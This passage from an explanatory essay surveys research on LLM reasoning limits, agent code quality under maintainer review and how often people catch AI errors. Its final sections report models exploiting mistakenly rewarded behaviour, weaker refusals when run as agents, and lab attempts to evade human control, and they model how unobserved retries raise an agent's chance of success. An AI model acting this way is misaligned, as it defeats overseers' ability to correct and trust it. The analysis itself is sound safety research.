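Writing intermediate steps is a much more efficient way to relax the limit than adding layers. If a model first writes "Ann's mother is Beth", the next pass can read that name in the text and look up Beth's father directly. Chen and colleagues prove that even a one-layer transformer can solve their chained task if it writes one step for each function. Peng and colleagues add that the number of steps a single layer needs can grow with the size of the problem, at least in proportion to √(*n*/*Hdp*) for long chains.

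The limit also applies to planning if a widely accepted conjecture about computer memory is true. In that case, a transformer with a fixed number of layers can't reliably tell whether a chain of permitted moves leads from a start to a goal once the problem is large enough. This result, too, concerns a model that answers without writing out its steps.

Peng and colleagues also tried short questions on GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Bard in January 2024 or earlier. In one, Alice is Bob's younger sister and Bob is Tim's elder brother, and the model has to say whether Alice is younger than Tim. All three models answered yes, although the question doesn't give enough information to tell. The theorem can't explain that mistake, because three people are far too few for it to apply and the models could reason step by step. The examples, which Peng and colleagues call anecdotal, look more like a failure to notice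 missing information.

Boman (2026) warns in *Localising Errors in Language Model Inference* that proving an architecture can perform a task doesn't show that a trained model has learned it, and that a model's failure doesn't show that the task is impossible for the architecture. Written steps give a model extra computation and a lasting record, but the record may be wrong, and later computation may not use it, as happened in the car wash follow-up.

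### Multiplication from familiar pieces

Another explanation is that models solve long problems by joining pieces they have already seen. *Faith and Fate* (Dziri, Lu and colleagues, 2023) tested this with GPT-3, ChatGPT and GPT-4 on multiplication, logic puzzles and an optimisation problem. Without examples to follow, ChatGPT got 55% of three-digit by three-digit multiplications right and GPT-4 59%, though these scores are now out of date.

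The team divided each multiplication into one-digit steps. To calculate 7 × 49, a solver multiplies 7 by 9 to get 63, writes 3 and carries 6, then multiplies 7 by 4 and adds the 6 to get 34, which makes the answer 343. A model that has learned this procedure should be able to apply it to longer numbers, while a model that relies on pieces of calculations from its training data should do well only on problems made up of those pieces.

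They then trained GPT-3 further on about 1.8 million multiplication questions and answers. It became nearly perfect on new questions of the sizes it had trained on, but its accuracy dropped sharply on larger ones. Training it on written steps produced the same pattern. Continuing the question-and-answer training for 420,000 steps, at a cost of $50,000, didn't improve its accuracy on larger questions either.

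Several other findings suggest that models rely on pieces they saw in training. The partial calculations needed for a problem had appeared in the training data more often when a model answered correctly than when it answered incorrectly. Models also learned shortcuts for parts of the answer. For example, a model can get the last digit of a product right without doing the rest of the multiplication, because that digit depends only on the last digits of the two numbers. On four-digit by two-digit problems, a size missing from the training data, 82.3% of the correct answers came with at least one mistake in the written steps, so those answers can't simply have followed from the steps.

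The link with training data is only a correlation, though. Multiplying numbers with many zeros or small digits could involve more familiar partial calculations and also be easier. Failure on larger problems also doesn't by itself show which pieces a model uses on smaller ones.

Since 2023, reasoning models have begun to train on problems with checkable answers, so they no longer learn only by imitating solutions. In 2025, GPT-5 completed more than 2,000 additions in one reply, although adding is easier than multiplying. UChicago News' *Why can't powerful AIs learn basic multiplication?* describes later research by Xiaoyan Bai, Chenhao Tan and collaborators, who reverse-engineered how models fail and succeed at four-digit multiplication. It reports that leading systems still fail at the task but that the research shows how to fix the problem. If researchers can fix the failure, it is weaker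 evidence of a lasting limit than the 2023 results seemed to be.

### A puzzle solver that can't leave a solved puzzle alone

Outsiders rarely know what data a commercial model was trained on, so some researchers train small models on data they have made themselves. In *How a Simple Puzzle Reveals the Jagged Edge of AI’s Abilities*, Bhatia (2026) did this with the 15 puzzle, in which the player slides numbered tiles around a 4 × 4 grid until they are in order.

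Bhatia generated a million random starting boards and solved each one with a conventional program. Each solution became a line of text, with 16 tokens for the starting board, one token for each move and a full stop at the end. A small transformer then learned to predict the next token, as an LLM does.

The model solved 99.9% of 3,000 new boards, and it made exactly the moves the program would have made in 2,996 of them. Memorization can't explain this, because the puzzle has more than ten trillion arrangements and the training data covered about 0.00001% of them.

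Bhatia then gave the model a board one move from the solution. It made several wrong moves and lost by trying to move a tile that couldn't move. It also lost when the tiles were already in order and it only had to write a full stop. It gave its first wrong moves probabilities above 97%, so these weren't close decisions.

Random boards are almost never easy. Only about one in three million is within 20 moves of the solution, so a million training puzzles would on average include fewer than one such board. Every training solution passed through a board one move from the end, so the model had completed that last move correctly many times. But it had almost certainly never seen such a board at the start of a line. It had learned to continue the program's solutions to scrambled boards, and this skill depended on how the solution began. The model therefore had a rule that worked nearly everywhere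 but differed from "put the tiles in order".

As Bhatia points out, people usually show the opposite pattern, getting easy boards right and failing on hard ones. The demonstration shows that a network can be nearly perfect at a task and still make an absurd mistake, and that the choice of training examples alone can cause this. It can't show that the same thing causes errors in a commercial LLM, whose training data is far more varied.

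### A rule that fitted all the training data

In *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025) used a similar approach to study written reasoning. They trained transformers from scratch on strings of letters and two operations. One replaces each letter with the letter 13 places later in the alphabet, returning to A after Z. The other moves the first letter to the end. The model receives a string and two operations, writes the result of the first, and then gives the final answer.

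For example, replacing the letters of BIRD gives OVEQ. Moving its first letter to the end gives IRDB, and doing this again gives RDBI.

When the test used the same combinations of operations as the training data, the models were right every time. The team then trained models on three of the four possible combinations and tested them on the fourth, which was moving the first letter twice. These models got both the written step and the answer right only 0.01% of the time.

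The written step was correct in 100% of cases, but the final answer was correct in only 0.01%. In the example, a model would write IRDB correctly and then get the final answer wrong. In the three combinations the models had seen in training, moving a letter was always followed by replacing letters. The models had probably learned the unintended rule "after moving, replace", which fitted every training example but gives VEQO here instead of RDBI.

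In another test, the models learned to do the operations in one order and then had to do them in the other. Their written steps were always wrong, but their answers were always right, because these two operations give the same result in either order. Correct answers were therefore not evidence of correct steps, or vice versa.

Zhao and colleagues conclude that models' written reasoning works on problems close to the training data and is otherwise a "brittle mirage". Models trained on strings of four letters failed on strings of three or five, often adding or dropping letters to make four. The pattern held in models of different sizes and designs, and in two larger open-weight models, LLaMA3-8B and Qwen3-14B, after further training on the same kind of data.

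They also offer a mathematical argument, which can be summarised as:

test error ≤ training error + 2*B*Δ + a term that shrinks as the training data grows

*B* is the largest possible error, and Δ measures the difference between training and test problems on a scale from 0 to 1. This is an upper limit on the error, so it shows that a model will do well when Δ is small, but not that it must fail when Δ is large. Once Δ reaches one half, the limit is at least *B* and rules nothing out. This is the case for a test made up entirely of unseen combinations, which has a Δ of 1.

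Training on only two operations also does little to make a model treat each one as separate. A model trained on hundreds of operations in thousands of combinations might well handle a new pair. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that their strings don't capture the variety of ordinary language, and that outsiders can't measure how far a question is from a commercial model's training data.

### Dallas, Texas, Austin

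Interpretability researchers study models' internal computations and have found intermediate conclusions in them. These would not be there if models only joined familiar inputs to familiar outputs.

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, which Anthropic researchers published in 2025, traces how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes the phrase "the capital of the state containing Dallas is". The researchers found an internal step that represented Texas, rather than a direct link from Dallas to Austin, and they could manipulate that step. The newsletter article *Ordinary LLMs Implicitly Take Reasoning Steps* describes how such manipulations test whether an internal step helps cause the model's output. When the researchers replaced the internal values for "antonym" with those for "synonym", the model completed "the opposite of small is" with "little" instead of "large".

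In the Dallas example, the model composed functions within a single pass, without writing anything down. The one-layer theorem doesn't rule this out, since Claude has many layers and learned the facts in training. But the example is evidence against the idea that models can't chain steps internally. Boman notes that these studies rely partly on a simplified replacement for the original model, and that the researchers describe the resulting explanations as incomplete.

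In July 2026, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic went further in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. They looked for internal patterns that make a model more likely to say a particular word later on, whether or not it is about to say it. To find them, they measured how a small change at one layer affects the model's final layer:

*J*(*ℓ*) = average of ∂*h*(final, *t*′) / ∂*h*(*ℓ*, *t*)

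Here *h*(*ℓ*, *t*) is the set of numbers inside the model at layer *ℓ* and token *t*, and *t*′ is the same token or a later one. The average covers a thousand prompts, so it reflects a pattern's general effect rather than its role in one sentence. The method turns the numbers at any layer into a ranked list of words. The researchers call the patterns it finds the J-space, after the Jacobian, the mathematical name for such a table of effects.

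Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) summarises the experiments. In one, Claude completed "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" with "8". The word "spider" appeared in the J-space but not in the prompt or the answer. When the researchers replaced the pattern for "spider" with the one for "ant", Claude answered "6".

The experiment on countries is better evidence of abstraction. Researchers asked Claude for the capital, language, continent and currency of France. Each time, they made the same change inside the model, replacing its representation of France with that of China, and Claude answered Beijing, Chinese, Asia and yuan. If Claude had stored a separate answer for each question, the same change would not have altered all four. Claude evidently used one representation of the country for several purposes, as a person does with an abstraction.

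### What Claude can do without the J-space

The researchers also removed the most active J-space patterns throughout the text. Claude still wrote fluently, classified sentiment, answered multiple-choice questions and found facts in passages about as well as before, but its performance on multi-step reasoning fell to near zero. Such a large contrast is hard to explain by slight damage to every step alone, although that would also hurt long chains of reasoning the most.

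Another replacement shows that a model can hold information without using it. While Claude read a passage in Spanish, researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space. Claude then said the passage was in French and, when asked for a famous author who wrote in that language, named Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez. But when asked to continue the passage, Claude did so in fluent Spanish. Anthropic suggests that well-practised skills run without the J-space, while less routine tasks depend on it.

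The answer "walk" to a question about a short trip might be one of those well-practised responses. Researchers could check this guess in Claude Sonnet 4.5, which is the source of several of the published examples and recommended walking in all ten of Wunderlich's runs. If the car's absence never shows up in the model's J-space, the model probably didn't work out the requirement. If it does show up and the model still recommends walking, the usual answer outweighed it.

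Anthropic studied its own models with its own method, which the researchers call imperfect. The method works best for ideas that fit in a single token, and its results for roughly the first third of the layers are hard to interpret. Anthropic has released its code, and the Hugging Face article *J-Space* reproduces a small example on an open model, a useful start but far from an independent replication of the main results.

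### Using prompts and training to isolate a cause

Asking a model to state the general principle before it answers should help if the model has learned the principle but doesn't use it. But stating the principle also means writing more tokens, which gives the model more computation, so an improvement could come from either the principle or the extra computation.

Boman proposes a way to test whether written reasoning helps a model through its content or through the extra computation it allows. The model would answer the same question with its own reasoning, with a correct trace supplied by the researcher, with the same trace containing one small error, and with irrelevant text of the same length. If irrelevant text helps as much as the correct trace, the benefit probably comes from extra computation. If one small error makes the answer wrong, the content matters. Boman reports no results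 yet.

Existing prompt experiments are less decisive. The effects of prompts range from 85 percentage points on the car wash question alone to almost nothing on Li and colleagues' matched questions. A prompt can evidently bring out an ability a model already has, but a gain on one question may not carry over to similar ones.

Training offers a cleaner test because researchers can control the examples. Zhao and colleagues added a few examples of the missing combination, about 15 in every 100,000, and their models quickly learned it. Dziri and colleagues gave GPT-3 well over a million examples of familiar sizes and saw no improvement on larger ones. The tasks differ, but the contrast makes sense if variety matters more than quantity, since a few examples of the right kind can exclude an unintended rule that fits a million others.

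Models can also learn to form the abstraction themselves. *AbstRaL* trains a model to remove a problem's context before solving it. This training should make the model less sensitive to names and numbers if misleading details cause its errors, but it should help much less if the cause is limited computation.

Gurnee and colleagues tried a related idea with ethical principles, training a model to state the relevant ones whenever someone interrupted it and asked it to reflect. Its behaviour then improved in the same situations even when nobody interrupted, although the training had never rewarded that behaviour directly. After training, words such as "honest" appeared in the model's J-space, and removing those patterns undid most of the improvement. This links the principles a model can state to what it does, at least in one setting. The same training would be worth trying on practical requirements,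 such as what has to be at the destination.

### Which explanations fit the gains of 2026

The limit on computation per token fits the rise in ARC-AGI-3 scores reasonably well, because it restricts a model that has to answer at once, and models that write notes or retain their reasoning can get around it. The theorems therefore can't support a prediction that LLMs will never solve long problems. They are also a poor explanation for the car wash mistake, which involves only a couple of facts.

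The idea that models merely join familiar pieces needs more revision. In its strong form, it implies that models will fail at anything that requires a new procedure. That is hard to reconcile with GPT-6 Astra's 62.7% on unfamiliar games, an OpenAI model's solution to an open mathematical problem, and the shared representation of France. A weaker form is still possible, in which the pieces are small and general enough to combine in new ways. But human mathematicians also build proofs from familiar steps, so this version doesn't distinguish models from people unless it specifies how large the pieces are.

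Explanations based on distance from the training data have a similar weakness, because anyone who has seen the results can call a success "close to the training data" and a failure "far from it." Bhatia and Zhao and colleagues avoided this problem because they knew exactly what their models had been trained on. To test such an explanation fairly on a commercial model, researchers would need to choose a measure of distance before looking at the scores.

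The explanation that models favour likely text best fits their uneven progress. Games and mathematics have clear right answers that developers can reward, which makes correct continuations more likely. Developers seldom have such a clear check for everyday requests with an unstated requirement, which would explain why models still did badly in July 2026 on the question about new tyres. If this explanation is right, training on a wide range of everyday requirements should reduce such errors, even for requirements that the training left out. If it removes only the errors that developers trained against, the models will have learned more answers but not the principle behind them.

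## Errors in real work, and whether people catch them

If AI developers mostly reward what a computer can check, models should do better on the parts of a job that automatic checks cover than on the rest. Software is a good place to test this prediction because programmers run automated tests to find out whether code works and also read one another's code to decide whether it belongs in the project.

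### Four levels of a program

The two kinds of check can give different results. In an invented example, a clinic's software texts patients to remind them of appointments, and some patients complain that they get the same reminder twice. The clinic asks an AI agent, a model that can use tools and work through many steps on its own, to stop the duplicates. The agent writes a function that sends at most one reminder a day to each phone number. The complaints stop, but a boy who shares his mother's number no longer gets a reminder when their appointments are on the same day.

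Code can go wrong at four levels:

- Line: a name has a typo, or a "less than" sign stands where "greater than" should.
- Function: the code runs but computes the wrong thing.
- Project: the function works but breaks something elsewhere, repeats code the project already has, or comes without documentation.
- User need: the code does what the request asked for, and the person who asked still doesn't get what they needed.

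The clinic wanted every patient to get one reminder for each appointment. The reminder function may be correct at the first three levels, but it fails at the fourth because it doesn't meet that requirement.

An automated test is a short program that runs the code and compares the result with the expected one. The agent's function would pass a test that queues two identical reminders and expects one to go out. A test with two patients who share a phone number would expose the mistake, but a programmer who thought of that test would probably not have made it.

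### Working code, unfinished work

METR, an organisation that measures what AI agents can do, compared the two kinds of check in its *Research Update* (August 2025), using 18 requests from two large open-source projects. The projects' own developers had taken between 20 minutes and four hours on each request, with an average of 1.3 hours. An agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet worked alone on each request and submitted a pull request, a proposed change that a project's maintainers can merge into the code or reject.

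The agent's code passed all the original developers' tests in 38% of runs (±19 percentage points). METR staff reviewed pull requests for 15 of the tasks and judged that none of the pull requests were ready to merge. The table shows how many problems they found.

| Problem | 11 that failed the tests | 4 that passed the tests |
|---|---|---|
| Core function wrong or missing | 11 | 1 |
| Too few new tests | 10 | 4 |
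| Documentation missing or below standard | 8 of 9 | 3 |
| Formatting or typing errors | 8 | 3 |
| Other quality problems | 7 | 2 |

Three of the four changes that passed the tests had a sound core function, and their problems were mostly missing tests, missing documentation and untidy code. METR estimated that a person would need an average of 26 minutes to finish each of the four. The estimate is rough and comes from people who don't maintain the projects, but it suggests the work was more unfinished than misunderstood. Both projects have hundreds of contributors and strict standards, so a smaller project might have accepted some of the changes.

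Missing documentation is still partly a problem of abstraction. The agent's instructions covered running the project's formatting checks and giving evidence that its solution worked, but not documentation. The agent had to infer from the rest of the project the rule that new functions needed documentation. This requirement was unstated, like the need to take the car to the car wash, but the mistake is easier to repair because one sentence from a reviewer is enough.

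### Lost purpose and loose ends

Three of METR's worked examples help to distinguish losing sight of a task's purpose from writing code in a poor style. In one, an agent was asked for a function that extracts part of a text, counting each visible character as one unit even if the computer stores it as several codes, as it does for many emoji. The function passed every test, and METR judged that it behaved identically to the human version, so users would notice no difference. But the agent didn't use the project's existing counting function and added unnecessary checks, which would leave maintainers with more code to look after. The agent's own tests and documentation were also inadequate.

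The second example comes from hypothesis, a library that generates test data for Python programs. A user had reported an error with type aliases, which are new names for existing kinds of data, such as "Point" for a pair of numbers. The agent fixed the reported error by making the library look up what an alias stands for and generate that. But hypothesis also lets users register their own methods of generating data, and the agent's code ignored any registered for an alias. Someone who had registered a method for "Point" that generated only points inside a certain map, for example, would get points from anywhere.

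The request didn't mention registered types, but a comment on it pointed to similar code and suggested handling aliases in much the same way. This is the clearest of the three cases of a lost purpose, because the error message goes away but the library no longer applies a choice its user has made. Two of the original developers' tests covered registered types, so they caught the mistake.

In the third example, the function had to perform an action on every item in a list. The agent's version then returned the list, while the human version returned nothing. METR found the request unclear on this point, and the tests didn't check it. A reviewer who treated the human version as the only correct answer would have wrongly recorded the difference as an error.

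### What maintainers would merge

For a larger study, *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), METR recruited maintainers, the people who look after a project's code. The study draws on SWE-bench Verified, a widely used benchmark of real programming requests with automated tests. Four maintainers from three of the benchmark's projects reviewed 296 pull requests by five models, the newest of which were GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. They also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had already merged. METR didn't tell them which changes were written by humans and which by models.

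The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human-written changes, so METR divided the models' acceptance rates by 0.68. After this adjustment, the models' scores were still 24.2 percentage points lower with the maintainers than with the automated tests. Without it, the gap was 34.9 points. If *A* is the average share of tasks where the code passed the tests and *M* the share where the maintainers accepted it, the two gaps give

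*A* − *M* = 34.9 and *A* − *M*/0.68 = 24.2

and therefore *A* ≈ 58% and *M* ≈ 23%. Maintainers thus accepted about four in ten of the AI changes that passed the tests, compared with about seven in ten human ones.

The 68% comes from 47 changes, so the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 55% to 81%, which would put the adjusted gap between about 16 and 30 points. There is little doubt that the gap exists, but its size is uncertain. The gap also varied by project, from 18 points for scikit-learn to 23 for Sphinx and 43 for pytest. A single maintainer reviewed all the pytest changes, so the gap there may be large because that reviewer was strict.

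METR asked the maintainers to ignore missing tests, the most common shortcoming in the earlier study. The maintainers rejected changes because the core function was wrong, the change broke other code, or the quality was poor. Over successive models, the errors shifted from the function towards the project as a whole. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests far more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found more faults in the core function of code that had passed. Claude Opus 4 improved mainly by producing working code of poor quality where earlier models had failed the tests, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved mainly in quality.

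When an agent's work was rejected for a faulty core function, the record doesn't show whether the agent misunderstood the purpose or made a mistake while carrying out a sound plan. We therefore can't use these records to test ARC Prize's claim that agents fail at work in the ways that models failed in its games.

The comparison with people is also unequal because the agents had one attempt and no feedback, while human developers usually revise their work after a first review. METR expects that better prompting would remove many of the problems, and doesn't claim to have found a limit on what the models can do.

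### Newer models

Maintainers' acceptance rates seemed to rise 9.6 points a year more slowly than test scores, but METR regards this as weak evidence. When it counted only models that led the field at release, the difference shrank to 4.1 points with a standard error of 12.1, which is compatible with no difference or with the opposite trend. In a forum discussion titled *Are LLMs not getting better*, one commenter objects that the study stops at Sonnet 4.5, just before a jump in quality that many programmers noticed with Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6. Another commenter merges everything an agent writes for a one-person project and deals with problems later. Most of the changes that maintainers rejected in METR's study would have been good enough for that person.

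In June 2026 Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, published a benchmark that tests whether maintainers would merge a model's code. More than 20 maintainers from 36 projects helped to build it. According to Hyrax's *FrontierCode* (2026), a company blog post, Claude Opus 4.8 had the top score on the hardest part, 13.4%. This score is weak evidence for Hyrax's conclusion that 86.6% of AI pull requests fail, because it covers only the hardest tasks, not ordinary requests. The tasks also differ from METR's, so the two results can't show whether models improved between 2025 and 2026. The 2026 result does suggest that the best model available in the middle of that year still seldom finished some difficult work to a maintainer's satisfaction.

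### What experts listed in 2025

Software is unusual in having tests. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) asked experts about a wider range of work and published the results in October 2025. The report, by Heitmann, Hinrichsen and colleagues (2025) in *Understanding AI Trajectories*, describes AI systems as of September that year. According to AISI's summary, *Mapping the limitations of current AI systems*, most of the experts believed larger LLMs would eventually be able to automate most cognitive work. Their doubts about existing models therefore didn't come from hostility to the approach.

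On reliability, AISI points out that models are often confidently wrong and seem poor at judging how much they know. This doesn't necessarily mean they lack the ability, since training may have rewarded confident claims. On adaptability, a deployed model has no natural way to keep learning from experience, whereas a new employee gradually learns what a role is for and which rules are flexible. Some of the experts thought AI could not take over most cognitive work without learning on the job. AISI also mentions an experiment in which Claude ran a vending machine and failed to make a profit.

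Some items on the experts' list have held up better than others. Most of the experts named a lack of original scientific insight as a major shortcoming, about seven months before an OpenAI model solved a famous open problem in mathematics. Performance on long tasks has also changed quickly. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February, reported that the best systems succeeded 50% of the time on software tasks that take people just over two hours, and 80% of the time on 25-minute tasks. It also described agents that a single pop-up advertisement could disrupt. By July, the forum post *Current Limitations of LLMs* (2026) interpreted METR's chart as showing that Claude Mythos had a 50% success rate on tasks of around 17 hours, 80% at around three hours and 99% at four minutes.

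The last of those figures matters most for unsupervised work. If mistakes came at a constant rate, a model with a 50% chance of finishing a 17-hour task would have a 99% chance of finishing one that takes

17 × ln 0.99 / ln 0.5 ≈ 0.25 hours

or about 15 minutes. The post's figure is four minutes, so short tasks seem to go wrong more often than their length explains. METR fits a smooth curve to its results, and the shape of that curve may account for part of the difference. But it is also what we'd expect if models sometimes fail at easy things for reasons unrelated to length.

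### How often people catch the errors

Errors on easy tasks would matter less if people noticed them. *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues, 2024) examined this in older models from the GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM families. Newer members of each family were more accurate overall but still made mistakes on tasks that people found easy. They were also less likely to decline to answer, and frequently gave a plausible wrong answer instead. People who checked the answers often overlooked the errors. Even among easy tasks, there was no range of difficulty in which users could rely on the model to be right or on the checkers to notice when it was wrong. The models are long out of date, but the findings about the checkers are still relevant because people have changed less than the models have.

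METR's maintainers did better. Besides code that had passed the tests, they reviewed 31 AI changes, covering 27 requests, that had failed, and they approved a change for only one of the 27 requests. If failing the tests means the code was faulty, they caught about 96% of the faults. The sample is small and METR didn't choose it at random, so the true share they would miss could be as high as 19%. Some of the tests may also have been wrong. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise coding evaluations* warns that tests written for one change can reject other valid solutions.

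The same maintainers also rejected 32% of the human-written changes that their projects had already accepted. It is hard to tell from these figures whether the maintainers were good at spotting errors or had high standards. The conditions also favoured catching errors, since experts reviewed code from projects they knew well, and METR paid them by the hour with a bonus for careful reviews.

Everyday users have less expertise and less reason to look closely. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* lists an October 2025 Associated Press article saying that Deloitte would partly refund the Australian government for a report with apparent AI-generated errors. Whoever checked the report before delivery had evidently missed them.

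People can also misjudge how much a model helps them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a trial in which experienced programmers believed that AI was making them faster when it slowed them down by 19% on complex tasks. The trial used tools from early 2025, so it is weak evidence of how much time current tools save. But programmers who can't tell whether a tool has helped them over a whole task may also be poor judges of when to double-check its work.

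Sometimes nobody checks an AI's work. Amplifying's *Coding Agents* counted 230 pull requests that AI agents wrote and larger open-source projects merged in May and June 2026, and 44.3% had no human reviewer on record. The share with a reviewer ranged from 33.3% for Claude Code to 87.5% for Cursor. Some of the people running the agents may have read the code without leaving a formal review, and it isn't clear how Amplifying chose its sample. Half of the changes by OpenAI's Codex were merged within 11 minutes, which leaves little time to read complicated code carefully.

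### When the obvious errors disappear

Obvious errors are the easy ones to catch, so there is a worry that better models will leave people with only the errors they can't see. If *e* is the share of answers that are wrong and *c* is the share of wrong answers that people catch, the share of wrong answers that get through is

*e*(1 − *c*)

Suppose that 10 answers in 100 are wrong, and that people always catch eight of these errors and never catch the other two. Then the error rate, *e*, is 10%, the share of errors caught, *c*, is 80%, and 2% of all answers are wrong and go uncaught. If a newer model makes only the two errors that people miss, *e* falls to 2% and *c* falls to zero, but the share of answers that are wrong and go uncaught is still 2%, so people are no worse off.

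Losing the obvious errors could therefore cause harm only indirectly, by changing what people do. A user who hasn't seen a mistake for weeks may stop checking, or may hand over more important work. METR's figures suggest why a reasonable reviewer might ease off. Suppose a reviewer rejects 96% of faulty changes and 32% of good ones. If half of all changes are faulty, three-quarters of the rejections are justified. If 5% are faulty, only about 14% of the rejections are justified, and the reviewer spends most of the effort objecting to good code.

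Training can also make errors harder to notice. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which feedback on a model's answers made the model more convincing to human evaluators but no more accurate. The error rate, *e*, stayed the same while the share of errors caught, *c*, fell, so more errors got through. This result counts more against training on human approval than against AI progress in general, because a reward based on the correct answer doesn't favour persuasive mistakes.

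Another model could do the checking. *Current Limitations of LLMs* calculates that if a model is wrong 10% of the time and a second pass catches 90% of its mistakes, the error rate falls to about 1%, for twice the cost. The post adds that this doesn't always hold. The second pass has to miss different things from the first, and many of the failures in earlier sections were the same from run to run. A model that recommended walking to the car wash in ten runs out of ten would presumably approve that answer when checking it. In the clinic case, a checker that also read the task as "remove duplicates" would find nothing wrong with the reminder function.

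### Testing a system where it will work

People who can solve hard problems can usually solve easy ones too. An accountant who can untangle a company's taxes can be trusted to add up a receipt. Models break this pattern often enough that a high score on a difficult test is a poor guide to how they will handle routine work. For example, replacing the correct option with "None of the other answers" lowers a model's score on medical exam questions, which makes its original results less reassuring.

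People can test a model on the work they want it to do instead of inferring its reliability from an examination. A hospital can try it on its own records while doctors watch, and a company can test it on the invoices it wants sorted. A mistake about a car wash then matters only if the work contains something similar. METR's studies support this approach, provided the test measures what people want from the work. The automated tests used real requests from real projects but still gave much higher scores than the maintainers did.

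How much testing is enough depends on how costly an error is. If a system makes no mistakes in *n* independent trials, the highest error rate *e* that is still plausible satisfies

(1 − *e*) to the power *n* = 0.05, so *e* ≈ 3/*n*

A system that makes no errors in 300 trials could still have an error rate of 1%. That may be fine for filing invoices, where someone will eventually notice a mistake. To be equally confident that the system gets fewer than one drug dose in 10,000 wrong would take about 30,000 trials without an error.

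The formula also assumes that future cases resemble the tested ones. *Making Machine Learning Safe for the World* (Carchidi, 2026), a policy report for the New Lines Institute, gives the example of a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025. Several of Waymo's self-driving cars stopped in the street when the traffic lights went dark. The company's remote operators, who help in such situations, appear to have been overwhelmed because so many cars needed them at once. The same could happen with chatbots, or any other system whose human backup can handle only a few failures at a time. Copies of one model share the same weaknesses, so an unfamiliar situation can make many of them fail together.

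Carchidi concludes that systems whose failure could injure people need to be guaranteed to give accurate output for their intended use, and the same output whenever the input is the same. He takes no position on whether models reason. He recommends spending $1.5 billion over five years on safety-critical research into systems that combine neural networks with explicit rules.

Consistency is the less useful half of that standard, because a model can be consistently wrong, as it would be if it always told people to walk to the car wash. Explicit rules wouldn't have prevented the clinic's error either, because "one reminder per phone number" is an explicit rule. It is also unclear what a guarantee would add to a measured error rate. Pilots and surgeons can't guarantee their performance, and their professions rely on training, checklists and second opinions. But those safeguards are based on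 long experience of how people fail, while experience of how models fail is shorter and goes out of date with each release.

### Safety rules in unfamiliar cases

Developers can't list every harmful action in advance, so they give models general instructions and rely on the models to recognise which actions those instructions rule out. For example, an agent might be allowed to clear out old files but told never to delete customer data, and then find a folder called "temp" that holds the only copy of last week's orders. The instruction protects the orders only if the agent recognises them as customer data despite the folder's name, and an agent that can recite the rule may still fail to do this and delete them.

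The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a simple example of an agent that learned the wrong goal. Researchers trained it to collect a coin that was always in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old location. It could still navigate well, but it had learned to go to that location instead of getting the coin. Both behaviors had earned the same reward throughout training.

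Refusals don't carry over fully to new settings either. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), models are often more likely to comply with harmful requests when they run as agents than as chatbots. This may be because they learned to refuse in conversations and do so less reliably when a request is one step in a longer task. But an agent's harness also gives it different instructions and tools, which could weaken its refusals even if its training generalises well. Some of the studies cited are from 2024 and 2025, so newer agents may behave differently.

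The hopeful reply is that stronger models will apply safety rules better for the same reason they apply other rules better. The better models' results on Li and colleagues' paired scenarios support this, and so does Anthropic's training on stated principles.

Lack of ability is only part of the problem. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites early evidence that more capable systems are more likely to discover and exploit behaviour that training rewards by mistake. A stronger model may be able to identify an instruction's purpose and still have learned to satisfy only the part that somebody checks.

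Applying a rule too widely also causes problems. An agent that refuses to delete any file is safe but useless, and its owner will soon give it broader permissions. Paired tests like Li and colleagues' would show whether an agent is too cautious or not cautious enough. For example, one folder could hold the only copy of the orders, and the other could hold a copy that is backed up elsewhere.

*Current Limitations of LLMs* describes a dangerous middle stage in which models have good enough judgement for people to trust them with responsibilities, but not good enough to handle those responsibilities. How long this stage lasts depends as much on people as on models, because people decide when to stop supervising.

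### Does unreliability also limit the danger?

An agent that generalises badly should be bad at harmful projects too. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that when models tried to evade human control in laboratory tests, they typically failed in basic ways or researchers detected them. Escaping control in the real world would require several abilities to work together over a long period, which the report judged beyond the systems of the time. *Current Limitations of LLMs* makes a similar argument and treats progress on reliability as a sign of how soon to worry.

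This protection is temporary if reliability keeps improving, and the safety report's evidence ends in December 2025. It also protects only against harm that requires sustained competence, not against mistakes such as deleting the wrong folder.

Repeated attempts weaken it further. Suppose a harmful plan has a 10% chance of working each time an agent tries it. With 30 independent attempts and nobody watching, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.9³⁰, or about 96%. Now suppose that each failure has a probability *d* of alerting someone who stops the agent for good. If *p* is the chance of success on each attempt, the chance that the agent ever succeeds is

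*p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*)*d*)

If *p* is 10%, this gives a 36% chance when people notice one failure in five, and 18% when they notice half. The chance is still 10% when they notice every failure, because the first attempt might work. A clumsy agent is therefore much less dangerous under close supervision than when it can fail unobserved and try again.
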